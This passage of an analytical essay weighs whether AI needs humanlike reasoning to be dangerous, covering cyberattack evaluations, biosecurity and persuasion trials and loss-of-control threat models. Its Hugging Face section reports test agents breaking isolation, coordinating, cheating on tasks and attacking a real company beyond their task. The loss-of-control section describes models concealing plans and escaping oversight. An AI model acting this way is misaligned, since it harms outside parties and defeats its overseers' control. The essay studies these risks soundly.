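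Even if AI has no fundamental limit, Premise 2 could also hold for a time if progress became too expensive or governments restricted it. A sceptic who relies on this has to forecast budgets and politics.

### The record of predictions

When the Clay Institute chose its Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, the mathematician Alain Connes called them "totally inaccessible to computers", according to The Week. His forecast lasted 26 years, longer than most such forecasts.

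Alexander accuses Pinker of a series of failures. By his account, Pinker doubted in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would become much more intelligent. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would still make the blunders Marcus had collected, such as failing to add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that they wouldn't, and GPT-4 got the sum right. In 2023 Pinker noted that models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote of AI that "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

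Alexander is Pinker's opponent here, and the claims about 2019 and 2022 are Alexander's paraphrases. The 2023 remark is less clearly mistaken than Alexander suggests, since something can improve a great deal without improving exponentially. Marcus's observations about sums were accurate for the models that existed then, and were wrong only as evidence of a lasting limit. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* fairly describes the division at the time, with Pinker and Marcus more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Aaronson and Alexander more impressed by its abilities.

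The Brookings article of July 2025 is a better test because it made definite claims. It said that language models showed no sign of the rapid improvement of 2022 and 2023, and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician. A year later, in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering on two research projects. But the Brookings article also said that recent gains were limited to science, mathematics, logic and coding, where answers are clear and training can reward them. That observation has held up much better, and taking it seriously would have made the proofs of 2026 less surprising.

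In 2025 Twilight Patriot tested his scepticism about AI and found that no model could list the Super Bowls in which the winning score was a prime number, and that image generators couldn't draw a third-quarter moon. Eleven months later, models usually passed the Super Bowl test by writing a short program, but still usually failed to draw the moon. He had said in advance that models might pass some of his tests, and he introduced new ones. That is honest, but if passing a test is never evidence that a model thinks, failing one can't be strong evidence that it doesn't.

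Predictions of rapid progress have failed too. In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. They didn't have it in 2023. Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists was wrong about jobs. *AI 2027*, a forecast published in 2025, predicted that AI agents would be great at helping with AI research by the end of that year. The forecasters later estimated that events were moving at about 65 to 75% of the pace they had predicted, so a development they expected in three years would take four to four and a half. That is a smaller error than predicting a plateau, although they were grading their own forecast, and it was still too early to check its most dramatic predictions.

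These examples don't show which side predicts better, because people tend to remember the embarrassing failures. Suppose sceptics and enthusiasts each made 200 predictions, and 20 of the sceptics' predictions failed while 100 of the enthusiasts' did. Each side could still fill an article with ten embarrassing quotations from the other. To compare them fairly, someone would have to collect every forecast made before a certain date, including the dull ones that came true, and score them all by the same rule.

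Timing also biases the comparison. A prediction that AI will never do something can be proved wrong at any time but never conclusively proved right, while a prediction that AI will do it by 2030 can't be proved wrong until then. So while AI is improving, the sceptics' mistakes tend to come to light earlier than the enthusiasts'. Several of the sceptics' mistakes are also closer to one big mistake than to five separate ones, because they all happened when larger models with better training improved at many things at once.

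Inferring a limit on future models from a current model's blunder has failed often enough to justify distrust, so a new blunder by itself should not worry or reassure anyone much. But the record gives no reason to think that every remaining human advantage will disappear on schedule, and the predicted dates that enthusiasts have missed are a reason to doubt the schedules.

A more useful forecast would name a task, the conditions and a date, and explain the obstacles. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official Yang–Mills problem, comes close. He told Mint that OpenAI's model could build on techniques from the 1980s when it proved that the theory exists, but that he sees nothing similar to build on for the mass gap, the part of the problem about whether the theory rules out massless particles. He guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". He gave no date, but later events can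 test his reason.

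## Whether a machine must reason like a human to be dangerous

Premise 3 is that a system without humanlike abstract reasoning cannot be a serious threat. In the spring of 2026, models that scored below 1% on unfamiliar puzzle games could take over a simulated company network from start to finish, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. These cases make the premise very hard to defend for cyberattacks and accidents. The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. The premise is most plausible for human extinction, which would require much more than any system has done so far.

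### Cyberattacks

To take over a company's network, an attacker has to find a weakness, use it to get in, and then repeat much the same process from machine to machine. This takes a lot of knowledge about software and the patience to keep track of what has worked. Abstract reasoning probably helps, but many weaknesses resemble known ones, and an attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attempt succeeded.

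Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A full attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it.

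The best published score on ARC-AGI-3 was then about 0.5%, so being far behind people at unfamiliar games evidently didn't prevent a model from carrying out a long attack. Mythos Preview's score on the games may never have been published, and it could have been much better at them than the models ARC Prize had tested. But two other models took both tests. Claude Opus 4.6, which set the 0.5% record, completed an average of 16 of the attack's 32 steps. GPT-5.5, which did no better on the games, finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts when the AI Security Institute tested it.

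Some models were already solving most of the older grid puzzles, so a score of 0.5% doesn't mean that a model has no abstract reasoning. The comparison therefore shows that a model can carry out such an attack with weaker abstract reasoning than people have, but not that it could do so with none.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no human defenders or defensive software, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The testers also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, a sample so small that the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about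 7% to 65%.

In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts. That increase could easily be luck. The same version also completed a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no model had managed before.

Abstract reasoning plausibly matters more in attacks on a defended network, where the attacker must improvise against people who change their tactics. But criminals can choose their targets, and many organisations have weak defences. A criminal can also do some of the reasoning himself, such as deciding whom to attack and what to demand, so the model only has to supply the skills he lacks.

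### The Hugging Face incident

An accident requires even less of a machine. It has to be able to do damage and have access to something it can harm, and then something has to go wrong. All three conditions held in July 2026, when OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found during a six-day investigation at OpenAI. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers.

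The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents looked for ways to cheat. They believed that the scoring software would check how they had reached their answers, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked.

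The agents were wrong about the scoring. OpenAI's version made no such check, and most of the agents already had an answer it would have accepted, so the attack did not improve their scores. In the puzzle game, Claude Opus 4.7 similarly stuck to a false theory about what a click did. A false theory in a puzzle game wastes only a few moves, but the mistake about scoring led skilled agents to break into a company that had nothing they needed.

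Some of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. In one case described by OpenAI, an agent paused, noting that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. The agents divided the work effectively in some places and got in each other's way in others.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, still scored below the estimated human average on ARC-AGI-3 that month, even with the harness that preserved its reasoning. However, an unreleased OpenAI model drove most of the attack, and outsiders don't know how well that model does on ARC-AGI-3's games.

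The numbers of agents and messages are less certain than the general course of events. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report. Its own account matches theirs on the main points, but it isn't fully independent because it drew partly on their investigation.

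### Whether human mistakes explain the incident

Yann LeCun responded to the incident by saying that the sandboxes were leaky, and some engineers who don't share his general lack of concern support this view. Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that some of the access OpenAI gave its agents was "entirely unnecessary". In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, criticized OpenAI for relying on an assessment made at the start of the test instead of reassessing the risk each time the agents gained new abilities.

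OpenAI admits to other mistakes. It ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. One of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. According to The Stack, the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

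The sceptics are largely right that people supplied the access and made the errors. But this isn't a good defence of premise 3, because serious accidents with most technologies also involve human error. A chemical plant, for example, is dangerous if an ordinary mistake can cause a serious accident.

The reply is more useful as an argument about how to prevent accidents. If leaky sandboxes were the whole problem, competent engineers could fix it without slowing AI development. The evidence for this is mixed. After the security problem on 5 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had misused, but by 8 July the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta models also hacked real systems during tests, which suggests even well-funded companies find such mistakes hard to avoid.

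According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run and that the training had reinforced it. OpenAI's view shouldn't settle the matter, since a company might prefer blaming a hard scientific problem to blaming its own poor security. But its account of the training is a specific reason to think that better sandboxes wouldn't solve the whole problem.

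### Biological weapons

Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would need knowledge, materials and practical laboratory skill. A language model can supply knowledge, but it can't do the laboratory work. Whether it makes such a person more dangerous depends on how much of the difficulty comes from lacking the knowledge.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus, using a harmless one. Half had internet access, and the other half also had the leading language models with some of their safety filters switched off. Both groups worked without a teacher for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

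Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to tell which group was better, since two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have made success about a quarter less likely or more than two and a half times as likely. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

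The participants' own reasoning seems to have mattered. In the group without AI, people who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The relationship was about as strong in the AI group, though less certain, so there was no sign that AI replaced this ability. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, probably because laboratory work is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

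The trial's main limitation for this debate is its date. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks, a weakness that newer models may have partly overcome. People are also getting better at using AI models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that newer models could do. But the trial also supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

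Studies done entirely on computers have more worrying results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three biology tasks that require both laboratory knowledge and programming. The agents did less well on the task that required new reasoning than on those that drew on published methods, which gives some support to sceptics who say that machines depend on familiar material. However, every agent beat the median human expert on all three tasks.

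In a smaller trial, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the company Reflection, novices had five hours to plan how to make a dangerous virus with help from either of two models. They did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help, but noted that the sample was small and included one outlier. A trial like that could easily miss a real effect.

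Premise 3 is therefore harder to judge for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. The mid-2025 trial found no clear increase in danger, but a lack of practical skill seems to have been at least as much of an obstacle as the limits of the models' reasoning. An untrained person would still contaminate their cells even with help from a model that was much better at abstract puzzles.

### Persuasion

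An AI system that can change people's minds could help someone run a fraud or a political campaign. If it had harmful aims, it could also talk its supervisors out of stopping it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this ability in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Their study was first released in June 2026 and revised in November as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

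In most of these conversations, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

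The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted opinion change better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at spotting false claims.

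This experiment is strong evidence that a machine can be more persuasive than experts without being better at abstract reasoning. Message for message, the machine was about as persuasive as a coached debater, and its advantage came from its speed. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the number of claims from the effect of message length, but neither has much to do with abstract reasoning.

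In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and professional canvassers raised it by about 7p. Giving an extra 21p to a well-known charity is a much smaller decision than handing over one's savings or letting an AI system out of a sandbox.

The effects also faded. In follow-ups, the AI's average effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations. The participants had agreed to take part and typically talked for 10 to 14 minutes, which few people would do with an unwanted political message. The study is therefore evidence that misuse is a real danger, especially where one conversation is enough, as in some frauds. It is weaker evidence that AI could control what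 a population believes for years.

### Loss of control and extinction

The kind of loss of control that most worries experts goes well beyond July's incident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). OpenAI's agents acted against the company's wishes for days before it stopped them, so the incident was an accident with some features of a loss of control.

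To escape control for good, a system would have to pursue a plan over a long time, hide it from the people watching, and keep enough computers and money to continue running after they discovered it. Some scenarios also assume that AI speeds up its own development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI systems improved over the previous year in tests of abilities that could undermine human control. For example, some models can distinguish tests from real use, and some can learn to disguise their plans to cheat. But the report concludes there is still "insufficient evidence" to determine reliably how such abilities would develop into a risk of losing control.

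That report came out in February 2026, before the Hugging Face incident. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described current abilities as insufficient for a loss of control, but its source for this was the February report. An October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rated the evidence as showing only "weak plausibility". It attributed this to immature testing methods and warned against concluding that the risk is low. Sceptics can fairly cite these reviews against claims that a takeover is imminent, but not as evidence that one can't happen.

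Premise 3 is more plausible for taking over the world than for hacking, because a machine that hacks can often make up for weak reasoning with many attempts. If each attempt to break into a computer has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success. This works only while failure has few consequences for the machine. A failed attempt to take over the world would alert everyone, and people would respond in ways the machine had never encountered. The machine would have to work out what they were doing from a few examples, which is abstract reasoning in the sense used here.

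Extinction would require still more. A system would have to reach people in remote places and overcome those who organised against it. To survive, it would also have to replace the human industry that keeps it running. Nothing in the 2026 incidents comes close to this.

AI could be dangerous without outwitting humanity, however. A person might use it to make an engineered pathogen and do much of the reasoning himself. People might also give up control voluntarily. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes this passive route in its definition of loss of control. If companies and governments hand over more and more decisions because the software is cheaper, they may eventually be unable to take back that control. This could happen without the machines planning it, though they would have to be useful enough for people to rely on them.

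### When people trust unintelligent machines

Some writers reverse premise 3 and argue that machines are dangerous because they reason badly and people trust them anyway. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, made this argument in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, published in the February 2017 issue of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*.

Bundy pointed out that the most successful AI systems of the time were expert at one thing and useless at everything else. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but couldn't move the pieces on a physical board. People who see such a performance tend to assume the machine is clever in other ways too. They may then trust a medical program with a disease it doesn't cover. He thought such mistakes threatened individuals but not humanity, unless a machine was given the power to use weapons of mass destruction.

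His example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan from 1983 to shoot down Soviet missiles soon after launch. The system would have had only seconds to act, so no person could have checked its decision. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, but people were there to question the alarms. Suppose a warning system makes one false alarm every 1,000 days, and people catch 99% of them. A false alarm would get past them about once every 270 years, compared with about once every three years if nobody were checking.

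Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), writing in the same issue, also thought AI was far from general reasoning, and they took this as a reason to consider the danger from superintelligence exceedingly small. They thought the serious threat was to jobs. Bundy agreed about superintelligence but thought the machines' limitations were themselves a danger.

Part of Bundy's case was that AI would remain a collection of separate narrow systems, but one language model can now write programs, discuss medicine and prove theorems. Uneven ability is still a problem, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by IISD, says that leading systems "may excel at some difficult tasks while failing at other, simpler ones". According to Inside Privacy, the report adds that agents could make unreliability more dangerous, because people have less chance to intervene before a mistake causes harm.

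The media scholar Nolan Higdon restated the argument in Random Length News in October 2026. He described a con artist who pretended to play for the San Francisco 49ers and spread the claim across the internet. When someone checked, a search engine's AI confirmed it. A careless person could have made the same mistake, but people may be less suspicious of a direct answer from a machine than of a page they have to judge for themselves.

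Higdon also presents the OpenAI incident as proof that AI is unintelligent and can't follow basic instructions, but that explains only part of what happened. Although the agents misunderstood how the scoring worked, some of them understood that the attack was outside their task and continued. The incident was serious because the agents were also skilled enough to find weaknesses in real systems that the engineers responsible for those systems had missed.

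Better machines won't necessarily remove the danger that Bundy described. Suppose a medical program is wrong in 10% of cases, and doctors check everything and catch 95% of the errors. Patients are then harmed by 0.5% of its decisions. If a new version is wrong in only 1% of cases but the doctors stop checking, patients are harmed by 1% of its decisions, which is double the earlier rate even though the program makes a tenth as many errors. A sceptic who convinces people that AI reasons badly may therefore make them safer from accidents, but only if they check the machine's work.

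The dangers differ enough in what they require that a single test of reasoning can't measure them all.

| Danger | Ability the machine needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: cyberattacks | Knowledge of software, persistence over many steps | Models that scored about 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3 completed much or all of a simulated attack, but against no active defenders (AI Security Institute) |
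| Misuse: biological weapons | Accurate guidance that makes up for what a person lacks, while the person supplies the practical skill | No clear benefit to novices in a laboratory in mid-2025 (Hong and colleagues). Agents beat the median expert on computer-based tasks in 2026 (Liu and colleagues) |
| Misuse: persuasion | Fluent argument and a rapid supply of claims | AI beat elite debaters and canvassers by text, but most of the effect faded within months (Hackenburg and colleagues) |
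| Accidents | Enough skill and access to do damage, with no need for good judgment | About 700 agents joined an attack on a real company, after human errors gave them the opportunity (Wijk and colleagues; OpenAI) |
| Loss of human control | Long-term planning, concealment and the means to keep running, or enough usefulness that people hand over control | Some relevant abilities have appeared in tests, but the evidence is insufficient to show how they would develop (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) |
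| Human extinction | The means to kill people everywhere despite resistance, supplied by the machine or by a person using it | No observed case, and no direct test of the whole combination |
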